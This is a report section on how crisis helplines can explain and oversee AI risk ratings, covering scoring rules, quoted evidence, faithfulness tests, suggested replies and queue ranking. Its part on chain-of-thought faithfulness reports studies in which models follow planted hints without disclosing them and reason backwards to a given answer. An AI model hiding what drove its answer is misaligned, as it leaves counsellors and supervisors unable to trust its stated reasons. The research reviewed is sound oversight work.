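Helplines can choose among four forms of explanation, which suit these readers to different degrees.

| Form | Input | Output | Typical failure |
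|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Answers to fixed questions | Points, a total and a threshold | An answer is wrong, or the form doesn't cover the danger |
| Quoted evidence | The conversation, sometimes with a risk level | Passages from the conversation | The quotes fit the rating but didn't produce it |
| Word-level attribution | The conversation and the model's score | A number for each word | The numbers hide how words work together |
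| Written rationale | The conversation, often with the rating | A paragraph of reasons | The model writes a convincing justification after the fact |

### A scoring rule

The Hangzhou helpline's rule for high risk is a good example because Deng and colleagues published it with the questionnaire. A caller is at high risk if they have thought about harming themselves and either have a specific plan or score at least 5 points for other risk factors. Rao and colleagues give the 5-point threshold for the same helpline.

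Severe depression is worth two points and moderate depression one. Callers get one point each for a past suicide attempt or self-harm, for suicide or self-harm among people they know, and for a low rating of their hope for the future. They get one more for a serious illness, a major life event or substance abuse in the past month, however many of these apply.

Suppose a caller has thought about suicide this week but has no plan. He is severely depressed and attempted suicide years ago. He lost his job last month and has been drinking heavily since.

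| Risk factor | Caller's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Severe | 2 |
| Past attempt or self-harm | Yes | 1 |
| Suicide or self-harm among people he knows | No | 0 |
| Hope for the future | Just above the cut-off | 0 |
| Illness, major life event or substance abuse | Lost his job, drinks heavily | 1 |
| Total | | 4 |

He is one point short, so the rule does not classify him as high-risk. A slightly lower rating of hope or a friend's suicide attempt would change that. A specific plan would make him high-risk regardless of his score. Stopping drinking would not lower his score, because losing his job already gives him that point. Anyone with the form can work this out in a minute without running a model, and a counsellor who sees the total might well ask about hope again.

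People can also see the weaknesses of a published rule. The maximum score is 6, so a caller without a plan needs nearly every risk factor to reach 5, including at least moderate depression. The definitions of mild and moderate depression overlap, so a caller with five of the listed symptoms could fit either, and the choice changes the score by a point. In the English version, the question about suicidal thoughts is whether the caller has ever thought about harming themselves, which covers many people who are in no danger now.

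The rule's reliability also depends on the answers entered. Rao and colleagues explain that counsellors don't read the questions out, because that could damage their rapport with the caller. Instead, counsellors use the questions to guide the conversation and fill in the form afterwards. Most questions allow only yes or no, so if a subject never came up, the counsellor has to guess, and a "no" lowers the score.

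The helpline's records don't always follow the rule either. Rao and colleagues studied 526 high-risk calls from 2022 and 2023, and 26 of them have no suicidal thoughts on record, which should have ruled out a high-risk label. Counsellors may have filled in the form incorrectly, or they may have overridden the rule for good reasons. Another 109 callers had suicidal thoughts but were not at high risk. Flagging everyone with suicidal thoughts would therefore score 0.88 on these calls, compared with 0.94 on PsyCrisisBench if every label there followed the rule. PsyCrisisBench draws on nearly the same calls from 2023, so it probably requires somewhat more judgement than the rule implies.

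Deng and colleagues didn't give this rule to the models they tested. Their instructions defined a high-risk call as an immediate and severe crisis that needs urgent intervention, and any other call as one where talking or a referral for longer-term help is enough. A caller who has a specific plan but calms down during the call is high-risk under the rule, but arguably not under the instructions. A model that chose the same label as the counsellors may therefore not have applied their rule, so the rule shouldn't be presented as an explanation of the model's answer.

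A helpline could have an LLM fill in the questionnaire, with a quote for each answer, and have ordinary software add up the points. The rule would then actually explain the decision, and a counsellor could correct a wrong answer and see the new total. Getting the answers right is the hard part. When Chiba and colleagues had an untuned model score callers on a clinical form and added up the results, the totals were little better than guesses.

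### Quoted evidence

Quotes are quick to check because the counsellor has just read the conversation. The CLPsych 2024 shared task, a competition at a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, tested how well LLMs could find relevant quotes. The organisers gave teams posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, along with each writer's risk level (low, moderate or high). The models had to pick out passages that supported this level and summarise the evidence. The test set contained 162 posts by 125 people, and experts had highlighted and summarised the evidence themselves for comparison.

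To measure recall, a program matched each expert highlight to the model highlight closest in meaning and averaged the similarity scores. For precision, it matched each model highlight to the closest expert highlight. Blanco-Cuaresma's best official entry had a recall of 0.907 and a precision of 0.912. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024) reports 0.922 and 0.912 for another entry.

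Recall barely separates good highlights from mediocre ones, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Blanco-Cuaresma ranked only tenth of 15 with a recall of 0.907, and all six models in that study scored between 0.894 and 0.910. When the organisers also penalised highlights that were longer in total than the experts', that 0.907 fell to 0.738. Length matters at a helpline because a counsellor may have to read the highlights between two messages.

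A bigger problem is that the organisers supplied the risk level, so the task tested whether a model could find support for a conclusion, not whether it would have reached that conclusion itself. A model that explains a mistaken flag in this way will pick out whatever in the conversation supports the mistake. The summaries give some reason for concern, because all six of Blanco-Cuaresma's models contradicted the experts most when the writer was at low risk, and the only example in the instructions was of a high-risk writer.

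In a 2026 competition, systems had to predict the risk level and find the evidence. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry tested on 1,635 posts by 153 people. It sorted posts into four levels, from indicators of risk to an actual attempt, and scored an F1 of 0.76 for its quotes. But one model chose the risk level and another chose the quotes, so even an excellent quote can't show why the first model chose that level.

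The system also left the evidence blank for every post it rated at the lowest level. Of those 550 posts, 37 belonged at a higher level, and a supervisor reviewing them would see no quotes that might reveal the mistake. The rule looked more accurate in testing than it was, because Hu and colleagues had removed 23 lowest-level posts in which annotators had marked evidence. A helpline would do better to show the most worrying passage for every caller, including those the model rates low.

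LLMs also make up quotes. *SAE-Audit* (2026) asked two LLMs to make predictions about 250 clinical trials and support them with exact quotations from the trial documents. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations were not in the documents. Software can easily catch invented quotes by searching the transcript for each one and discarding any it doesn't find. Blanco-Cuaresma went further and restricted each model's output to words from the post, in their original order.

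A genuine quote can still mislead without its context. "I won't be here next week" means something different if the next message is about a holiday. Each quote should link to its place in the conversation so the reader can see what came before and after.

### Word-level attributions

An attribution method gives each word a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's score, and a screen can show these numbers as darker or lighter shading. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, work without access to the model's inner workings. LIME changes the text many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original model for similar texts. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result fairly among the players.

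Suppose a model gives a message a risk score of 0.10 with neither "goodbye" nor "tonight", 0.30 with only "goodbye", 0.20 with only "tonight", and 0.80 with both. Adding "goodbye" first raises the score by 0.20, and adding it after "tonight" raises it by 0.60. The Shapley value of "goodbye" is the average of these increases, 0.40. For "tonight", the two increases are 0.10 and 0.50, which average 0.30. The two Shapley values add up to 0.70, the difference between the score with neither word and the score with both.

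The arithmetic is correct, but a counsellor who sees 0.40 and 0.30 can't tell that neither word had much effect alone and that the combination caused the alarm. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that these methods show which parts of the input had the most influence but not what the model has learned to associate with them, and that people may wrongly assume it reasoned as they would.

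Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible combination of words, which is infeasible for an average Hangzhou transcript of 6,500 words. Software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations or treat each of the caller's turns as one unit. Removing words also creates broken sentences unlike anything a caller would write, which may affect the model's output.

Attributions are probably most useful to an auditor. When experts reviewed explanations of one model's ratings, Rao and colleagues found that the model sometimes relied too heavily on negative emotional words and flagged callers who weren't suicidal. Adding up word scores over thousands of calls could reveal the same problem faster and show which words caused it. A counsellor with a caller waiting will find two quoted sentences more useful than a page of shaded words.

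### Written rationales

A written rationale is the easiest form of explanation to read. It can connect facts from different parts of a call, such as an earlier suicide attempt and a recent bereavement, and explain why they matter together. It is also the hardest form to trust, because many rationales are generated to justify a conclusion that was already set.

Chiba and colleagues trained their model on such rationales. To generate them, they gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the transcript with its notes on the caller's voice, the experts' crisis level and the criteria of the clinical form, and prompted it to explain the level step by step. In their example, the caller sounds sad and anxious and has a history of self-harm, but answers clearly, attends school and has plans. The rationale gives each of the form's three areas a score of 2 and ends with a rating of no crisis. This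 is reasonable, but the same facts could support a rating of low crisis. If the experts had chosen that rating, gpt-oss-120b would probably have generated an equally fluent rationale for it.

Chiba and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The experts had rated only the overall crisis level, not the three areas, and the researchers don't treat the rationales as clinical truth. They used them as extra training material, which slightly improved the model's F1 score. During training, the model predicted the level and wrote the rationale in separate passes. The gain therefore shows at most that training a model to write rationales helps it classify calls, not that a rationale explains any particular classification.

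Rao and colleagues' explanations were less directly connected to the decisions they described. Their classifier first turned the caller's words into 3,072 numbers that a human reader cannot interpret. GPT then wrote an explanation from the transcript and the classifier's rating, without information about how the classifier had reached that rating. Two experts scored the explanations on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and clarity. Explanations of correct ratings scored higher overall, but the experts found even the explanations of wrong ratings clear. A clear explanation is therefore no evidence that the rating is right, and it may persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong one.

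Checking each claim in a rationale separately helps only partly. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students examined 359 claims from rationales about 50 interviews. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.42 on whether the patient's words supported a claim, 0.58 on whether the model's inference was correct, and only 0.04 on whether the model had judged the severity correctly. A risk assessment is also a judgment of severity, so a helpline can't assume that two supervisors reading the same rationale would agree on whether it justifies the rating.

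Rationales also take time to read. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of models that can work through a problem in writing before answering. Outputs averaged about 740 words with this mode on and 165 with it off, which at ordinary reading speed is about three minutes compared with 40 seconds. The longer reasoning generally improved the models' judgement of mood but didn't consistently help them assess suicidal thoughts, plans or overall risk. Deng and colleagues warn that long outputs may burden counsellors unless they fit the way a helpline already works. A sensible arrangement would give the counsellor two or three lines and keep the rest for a supervisor. The full text would need the same protection as the transcript, because it repeats much of what the caller said.

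### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is partly measurable. If certain passages produced a rating, removing them should change it, and the passages alone should be enough to reproduce it. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, turned these two ideas into measures that researchers still use. Let f(x) be the probability of high risk that a model gives for conversation x, and r the passages that the explanation cites. In the version in *SAE-Audit*, the measures for one conversation are

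comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x without r)|

sufficiency = |f(x) − f(r alone)|

A tester averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over many conversations. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the rating depends on the cited passages and removing them should change it a lot. It should have a low sufficiency score, because the rating should hardly change when the model sees only those passages. The tester repeats both measurements with random passages of the same number and length, since removing any large piece of a conversation may shift the rating.

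Suppose a model gives a caller a 0.90 probability of high risk and cites three sentences.

| Passages | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three cited sentences | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Three random sentences | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The cited sentences clearly matter. If removing them had lowered the probability only to 0.87, the model would have been relying partly or entirely on something else.

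The test can't distinguish these two possibilities, and helpline conversations often contain several signs of danger. A caller who has a specific plan and also scores 5 points is high-risk under the Hangzhou rule for two separate reasons. Removing every mention of the plan leaves the rating unchanged, so the plan gets a comprehensiveness of zero even though it was a valid reason for the rating. A tester can reduce this problem by removing suspected reasons in pairs as well as one at a time. Using absolute values also treats a passage whose removal raises the risk the same as one whose removal lowers it, so the plus or minus sign is worth keeping.

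LLMs' outputs also vary from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that, partly for this reason, existing tests are poorly suited to models' explanations of themselves, and that a single run is weak evidence. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A helpline should therefore run each version of a conversation several times, and measure accuracy with explanations turned on if staff will use the model that way.

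A model's accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than explanations of wrong ones. This may be partly because easy questions can contain redundant clues, so a model could still answer correctly without the clue cited in its explanation. Whatever the cause, a helpline can't conclude from a high F1 score that the reasons shown on the screen are the ones that led to the model's decision.

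Afolabi and colleagues ran a removal test on three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. For each step in a model's explanation, they blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. For ChatGPT, removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but this result is shaky because the model had only about eight wrong answers. The low overall figure is more reliable, though redundant clues may again explain part of it.

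### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before they answer, but it may not accurately record how they decided. Researchers test this by asking a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning disclosed the hint 70% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. QwQ-32B, the best open model for overall risk on PsyCrisisBench, disclosed the hint in 56% of its cases.

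Models disclosed about 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54% of those that gave a professor's opinion and 36% of those that stated the model had given the same answer before. A helpline model could encounter information like the last two. If the record includes a note that an experienced counsellor, or the model itself, rated a caller as low-risk last week, the note could lower today's rating without appearing in the model's stated reasons. A helpline can check for this by adding a false note of this kind to some test conversations.

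A helpline that shows staff or stores only the model's final answer may be discarding the most informative part of the output. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote Chiba and colleagues' rationales, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The commercial models did worse in Afolabi and colleagues' version of the test, which looked at the explanations they gave with their answers. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all followed a wrong hint in at least 74% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

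Older results were also lower than Young's. In a 2025 study that Young cites, by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the Beijing helpline work), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed them 75% of the time. Improvement probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient. Judging Young's data a second way raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

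Models can leave things out of their stated reasoning even when no one has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered yes both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to the same question with X and Y swapped, and gave reasoning for each answer. A helpline that uses a model to rank callers could run the same check by asking which of two callers is at greater risk, then asking again with their order reversed. Models can also reason backwards from an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, then produced whatever intermediate value would lead to 4.

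Chains of thought still have some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is more encouraging for hard problems than for helplines, because Deng and colleagues found no significant difference on PsyCrisisBench between the best reasoning models and the best other models on any of the four questions. If a model can rate a call just as well without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning may have little effect on the rating.

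*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favorable to models' explanations of themselves. It measures how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when a detail of the case changes. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a helpline that wants a rationale should get it from the model that made the rating. Having a second model explain the first one's answer, as Rao and colleagues did, is probably worse. The same measure would work well with staff. A supervisor could read a rationale, predict what the rating would be if the caller had made no earlier attempt, and then run the altered conversation to check.

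### Interpretable models or tested black boxes

Some researchers conclude that explanations added to an opaque model, or black box, aren't good enough when lives are at stake. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that are interpretable in themselves. Rudin reasoned that an added explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least when the data already consists of meaningful measurements.

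Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the opposite the same year. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, a helpline should test how well a model performs on callers like its own, because careful testing protects callers better than a plausible explanation of each decision.

The experiments on rationales support Rudin's distrust of added explanations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that asking an LLM to explain itself can't guarantee a faithful explanation. But London could accept these findings and argue that they show why testing matters more. Rudin and London disagree about whether testing alone is enough, and about what a helpline would lose by insisting on an interpretable model.

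A scoring rule can be applied to a helpline conversation only after thousands of words have been turned into answers to its questions. If the counsellor does this, the helpline saves no time, and if an LLM does it, part of the process is again uninterpretable. In Beijing, the counsellors' simple scale predicted later suicidal behaviour almost as well as the best early speech model, while a newer and more complex model did clearly better on a different set of calls. A scoring rule may therefore be less accurate than a complex model, but nobody has measured the difference on the same callers.

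London's argument is weaker for helplines than for hospitals, because researchers running a drug trial can find out what happened to the patients, while a helpline's tests usually measure only how well a model's decisions match those of counsellors. Reading the reasons for the model's decisions is one of the few ways to notice that it has learned the counsellors' mistakes.

Some designs fall between the two positions. In rationale extraction, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* describes, one network learns to select the passages that matter for a prediction, and a second network, trained with it, makes the prediction. If the second network sees only the selected passages, a reader knows exactly what text it could use. *SAE-Audit* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into concepts that people can try to name. A simple formula then added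 up the strengths of the concepts, each multiplied by a weight. For predicting whether a clinical trial would be completed, this gave more faithful explanations than either LLM's rationale. Both designs remain partly opaque, because a reader still can't tell why the first network chose those passages or whether a concept means what its label suggests.

The questionnaire filled in by an LLM, with quotes, seems the best starting point for flags during a conversation, provided its answers prove accurate enough. Counsellors already know the questions and can correct the answers. A black box could run alongside it to catch callers whose danger the questionnaire doesn't cover, and a supervisor could review the conversation whenever the two disagreed. For ranking a queue, most of the questionnaire will still be blank after a caller's first three messages. A helpline that wants to rank callers then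 has little choice but to use a black box, and has to justify it with tests on its own callers.

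## How counsellors and models divide the work

A well-explained flag helps a caller only if someone is free to act on it. Staff make nearly every decision in some arrangements, while in others a caller may wait or talk to the model for some time before a person steps in. The table starts with the arrangement in which the model does the least.

| What the model does | Who decides | What staff see | How they overrule it | If nobody responds |
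|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the record | The counsellor | An editable summary | Change or delete it | The draft waits, or enters the record unchecked |
| Suggests replies | The counsellor | Drafts, or examples from earlier chats | Write something else | The caller gets nothing from the model |
| Gives a second opinion on risk | The counsellor, then a supervisor | A risk level or flag, ideally with quotes | Keep their own rating | The counsellor's rating stands |
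| Ranks the queue | The model, unless a supervisor steps in | A reordered list of waiting callers | Move a caller up, or assign a counsellor directly | The model's order stands |
| Speaks to the caller first | The model, until a person joins | The conversation so far, perhaps with a summary | Take over the conversation | The caller keeps talking to the model |

What happens when nobody responds is the best guide to how much a helpline has delegated.

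### Drafting the record

After each contact, counsellors write up what happened and choose categories for the caller's problems. Tech Matters has tested LLMs on both jobs in Aselo.

The developers first compared four summary formats, from short notes to long structured ones. Human raters and LLM judges both preferred the longer, structured formats. Counsellors wanted to be able to edit the text without spending much time correcting it. In the version that helplines tried, a counsellor clicks once and gets three editable paragraphs.

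During this beta test, counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries and marked 81% of those "very accurate", which is roughly half of all the summaries. The quality of the unrated ones is unknown. Some counsellors may have skipped the rating because they were satisfied, others because they were too busy to read the text. When they marked a summary as inaccurate, it was usually because the conversation had been too short for a three-paragraph summary. The next version takes conversation length into account. Counsellors who have just finished a conversation should be good at spotting false statements about it, but they may be worse at noticing omissions, because a fluent summary gives no sign of what is missing.

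The tool also seems to have saved some time. With it, wrap-up (entering data after a chat) took under 30 seconds for more chats and between 2 and 60 minutes for fewer. Tech Matters calls the effect small but statistically significant. At ordinary reading speed, though, a person can read only about 120 words in 30 seconds, so some of the quickest counsellors may have skimmed the summary or not read it at all. Tech Matters reports that counsellors often used the summaries largely unchanged, but the published figures don't show whether this was because the summaries were correct or because counsellors hadn't read them. A supervisor could check by comparing a sample of unchanged summaries with their transcripts.

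A helpline also has to decide what happens when a counsellor moves on to the next caller without opening the draft. Leaving the record empty is safe but doesn't help whoever makes the follow-up call. Saving the draft, clearly marked as unchecked, is probably better, as long as the mark stays with the text wherever it goes. The helpline should be stricter with statements about risk, such as "the caller has no plan", and could keep them out of the record until a counsellor confirms them.

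Tech Matters started with assigning categories to contacts, which looked like the easier task. Counsellors at one helpline choose up to three of 163 categories for each contact. The developers gave redacted transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared its choices with a crude baseline that always picked the three most common categories. The model beat the baseline at two of three helplines, and did better still when the developers grouped the categories into broader themes.

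Counsellors then explained that the long list didn't overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. About two-thirds of all labels did come from the ten most common categories. Counsellors had more trouble remembering how overlapping categories differed and finding the rarer ones. A model that predicts the three most likely categories mostly saves them work they already do quickly. Short definitions beside each category and a decent search box might help more, and neither requires an LLM. Tech Matters has paused its AI experiments on categories and is redesigning them with the helplines. It still thinks AI might help spot new issues in the summaries, since helplines sometimes add a category after noticing a pattern there.

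### Suggesting replies

The best evidence on suggested replies comes from a randomised trial of the assistant at 113, the Dutch helpline. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, describes how the tool works. When a counsellor asks for help, it compares the current conversation with 3,816 past chats that callers had rated positively. It then shows the five most similar situations one at a time, each with the three messages that led up to it and what the counsellor wrote next. The researchers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would put the suggestion in their own words.

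In a randomised trial, 27 counsellors had the tool and 21 worked as usual. After each of up to ten shifts, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.5 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

The trial was too small to settle whether the tool helps. The researchers had planned for 74 counsellors, and of the first 40 to sign up, only 15 completed any questionnaire. Counsellors with the tool returned 2.7 questionnaires each on average, compared with 4.4 in the other group, so the two sets of answers may not be fully comparable. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval for the tool's effect on confidence, from about 1 point worse to 0.3 points better. The calculation treats each questionnaire as independent, so the true interval is probably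 wider. A large gain in confidence looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. Confidence is also an indirect measure, because a counsellor can feel more capable without helping callers more, or the reverse.

The records of how counsellors used the tool are more informative. The researchers could label 180 uses. In 28 of them, the counsellor opened the tool at the very start or end of a conversation, probably to try it out. In another 88, the counsellor had already replied, the caller was still writing, or the counsellor asked for suggestions again although the conversation had not changed. The remaining 64 uses came at a sensible moment. In 53 of these (83%), two of the researchers judged that at least one of the five suggestions contained something usable. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of the 53 cases, borrowed parts of one in 21 and wrote something different in 17.

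The suggestions were fairly good, but counsellors made nearly two-thirds of their requests when suggestions were of little use. Salmi and colleagues suspect a lack of practice or trust. Counsellors who looked at the tool after replying may also have wanted to compare their own answer with someone else's. Conversations in which counsellors used the tool averaged 66 minutes, compared with 52 for the others. The researchers take this as a hint that it appealed to counsellors in difficult conversations, though a longer conversation also gives a counsellor more chances to use it.

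The tool worked best when the caller's message was short and the situation common, such as a caller's reluctance to tell people close to them about suicidal thoughts. Good matches were harder to find for long messages about unusual, personal circumstances, which are probably where an inexperienced counsellor most needs help. A modern LLM could write a suggestion for a situation that no past chat resembles, but that suggestion would lack the main attraction of 113's design, which is that a real counsellor once sent each reply to a caller who was then happy with the chat.

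In an older experiment that Neville mentions, published by Ashish Sharma and colleagues in 2023, AI revised messages that human supporters had written on TalkLife, a peer support app. The researchers concluded that this collaboration made the conversations more empathic. Feedback on a draft would suit counsellors who want to check their own answer, provided it arrived before they pressed send. But TalkLife's supporters are peers, not crisis counsellors, and a more empathic message can still leave out a necessary question about suicide.

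Neville found that some Crisis Text Line volunteers already ask ChatGPT for advice. One described choosing one or two of its points, adding an idea and sending the result, even though the helpline provides its own expert-checked material. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct*, updated in March 2026, now forbids volunteers from using outside AI for anything connected with a conversation, including drafting replies or asking about the helpline's rules. The ban is right for confidentiality, but it is hard to enforce on remote volunteers and doesn't help a volunteer who is stuck and wants a quick answer. A helpline with such a ban needs to make its approved material, or a supervisor, at least as easy to reach as ChatGPT.

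Salmi and colleagues propose that the tool could offer help automatically when a counsellor hasn't acted for a while. That might improve the timing, although the counsellor may be thinking or busy with another caller. A helpline should not let the software send a draft automatically after such a delay, because the caller would then be talking to a model without knowing it.

### A second opinion on risk

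Counsellors at Crisis Text Line already bring in a supervisor when they judge a texter to be at high risk, according to *Text Psychometrics*, a study of the service's conversations. The supervisor then decides whether the texter is in immediate danger and unable to make a safety plan, and may contact emergency services. Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021) reports that each supervisor watched three to 20 live conversations and could step in at any time. Nobody can read 20 conversations closely at once, so a model could help by pointing to the one that has just become more dangerous.

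*Text Psychometrics* proposes models that would alert the supervisor earlier or give the counsellor and supervisor another view. But its test set contained only 2,152 callers who had suicidal thoughts without a plan, means or timeframe, and 206 whose conversations led to an emergency intervention. Counsellors can usually tell these two groups apart without help. They would value a second opinion most on callers in between, such as someone who has a plan but no timeframe, and the test did not include those callers.

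In *Detecting Crisis*, an old post from after December 2017, Crisis Text Line expected a model that followed risk throughout a conversation to detect suicide risk five to ten minutes faster than a counsellor. This was a forecast, and a fair comparison is difficult because counsellors ask about thoughts, plans, means and timing in order, and may suspect danger well before they record it.

It is better for the counsellor to rate the caller before seeing the model's rating. If the model's rating is on the screen from the start, the counsellor's assessment is no longer independent, and automation bias becomes more likely. Suppose the counsellor chooses "moderate" and the model's rating is "high", with a quote from a message that arrived while the counsellor was typing. The counsellor can ask the caller about the message, and either raise the rating or keep it and note why. If the counsellor's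 rating is the higher one, it should stand, because a lower rating based only on the text is a poor reason to set aside the counsellor's concern.

If the counsellor doesn't respond to a higher rating within a minute or two, the flag should pass to the supervisor. Otherwise only the counsellor would receive it, and a counsellor absorbed in a difficult conversation is the person most likely to overlook it. The supervisor can read the exchange and decide that no action is needed, but the flag should stay open until someone has made that decision.

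### Ranking the queue

Crisis Text Line has published more about ranking than any other helpline discussed here, although most of it is old. When it launched in 2013, its software searched each caller's opening messages for about 50 words that staff had chosen by instinct. Any match moved the caller to the top of the queue and highlighted the conversation in orange, so the software treated "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" as an emergency. Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a model that learned which words and phrases were typical of callers whom counsellors later rated as high-risk. The model cut false alarms by 52% and missed cases by 13% on more than 45,000 new conversations.

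A neural network came next, and according to *Detecting Crisis*, the helpline could then answer 94% of high-risk callers within five minutes. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, also cite a figure from the helpline showing that the median wait for high-risk callers fell from eight minutes to three. Before the change, a quarter of high-risk callers waited over 35 minutes; afterwards, a quarter waited over 11 minutes.

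These improvements are valuable if they hold up, since half an hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger. But the figures cover only high-risk callers and don't include how much longer everyone else waited, including anyone the model wrongly ranked low.

The helpline retrained its model on the survey that counsellors fill in after each conversation. These surveys are a sensible source of labels, but if the model ranks a caller low and the caller gives up before anyone answers, there is no survey. The model therefore can't learn from what may be its worst mistakes. To label these cases, a supervisor would have to read the opening messages of callers who left the queue.

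Swaminathan and colleagues give a fuller account of a similar system at a large American telehealth provider. It looks for crisis-related terms in patients' messages, then uses a simple statistical model, not an LLM, to score the messages that contain one. If the score is high enough, the software posts the message to the crisis team's Slack channel, with the time the patient sent it and a link to the patient's record. A specialist reads it, decides what to do and marks the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Staff also read the messages that the system doesn't flag, as part of their usual work, so they still see a crisis it misses, but later.

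In October 2022 the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's triage was between 8 and 13 minutes. Before the system was introduced, the average response took more than nine hours. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed, but a drop of this size is hard to explain without the system. Specialists reacted to a flag in a minute or less, so almost all the delay came before the flag reached them.

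Only about one message in 200 was a real crisis, but 66% of the flags were correct, which is high for such rare events. The reported sensitivity of 97.5% may be too high, because one table lists 28 crisis messages that the keyword search excluded, while the error analysis mentions only four. If 28 is right, the system found about 93% of crises.

A helpline shouldn't expect such high precision. Many of the telehealth messages were routine, such as thanks for arranging an appointment, and even a simple model can dismiss those. An earlier test used harder messages, many of them sent in the week before a patient's crisis. In that test, the system left only 12% of the non-crisis messages unflagged, and 35% of its flags were right, compared with 33% if it had flagged every message. Most people who contact a helpline are distressed, so their opening messages probably resemble the harder set.

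Ranking phone calls is harder because callers usually say nothing until someone answers. *Feasibility of Mental Health Triage Call Priority Prediction Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that predicts priority from the sound of the caller's voice, without using the words. On 459 helpline calls, it had a balanced accuracy of 92% (the average of its accuracy on high-priority and other calls). But it essentially measures whether a voice sounds positive or negative, and a caller who has decided to attempt suicide may sound calm.

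At Crisis Text Line, according to Counseling Today, supervisors sorted the incoming texts too, assigning the most urgent straight away and leaving others for the next free counsellor. To overrule a model's ranking, a supervisor needs a screen that shows each caller's opening message and waiting time, including for those near the bottom. The helpline also needs a maximum wait, after which a caller moves up whatever the model's score. Otherwise, a low-ranked caller could wait indefinitely during a surge as new callers with higher scores keep arriving. If the model stops working, the queue should return to order of arrival and the supervisor should get an alert.

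### Speaking to the caller first

McBeth (2026), in *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service*, reports that New Zealand's telehealth provider planned to introduce a model in May on the web chats of 1737, a mental health line, and Women's Refuge, a domestic violence service. The model asks people why they have made contact, gathers background and continues the chat until a counsellor connects. According to Microsoft's *Whakarongorau Aotearoa New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI Welcome service*, this appeals to staff because counsellors have had to begin each chat knowing nothing about the person or the problem, and mental health contacts now last 50% longer on average. Microsoft supplies the technology, so it has an interest in presenting the service well.

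The Otago Daily Times article *AI tool to assist with telehealth mental health calls* reports that the tool would give empathetic responses but no clinical support. This limit is reasonable, but callers may not keep to it. When asked why they are getting in touch, a caller may answer that they intend to kill themselves tonight, and whatever the tool writes next matters clinically. The queueing model in *When AI Listens First* (2026) more realistically treats such a system as a source of emotional support as well as a screening tool.

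DistressBench, which scores replies to simulated crises, is the most detailed test of what models write in a crisis. The highest-scoring model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, compared with 98.7% for clinicians' replies. But Rein and colleagues point out that the clinicians could see the checklist as they wrote, so the gap doesn't measure how much better a person would do in a live chat. A model with a high average score can also leave out something serious. Muse Spark met every criterion in 40% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2%.

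Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The table shows the share of weighted criteria they met on five of the seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model on that dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
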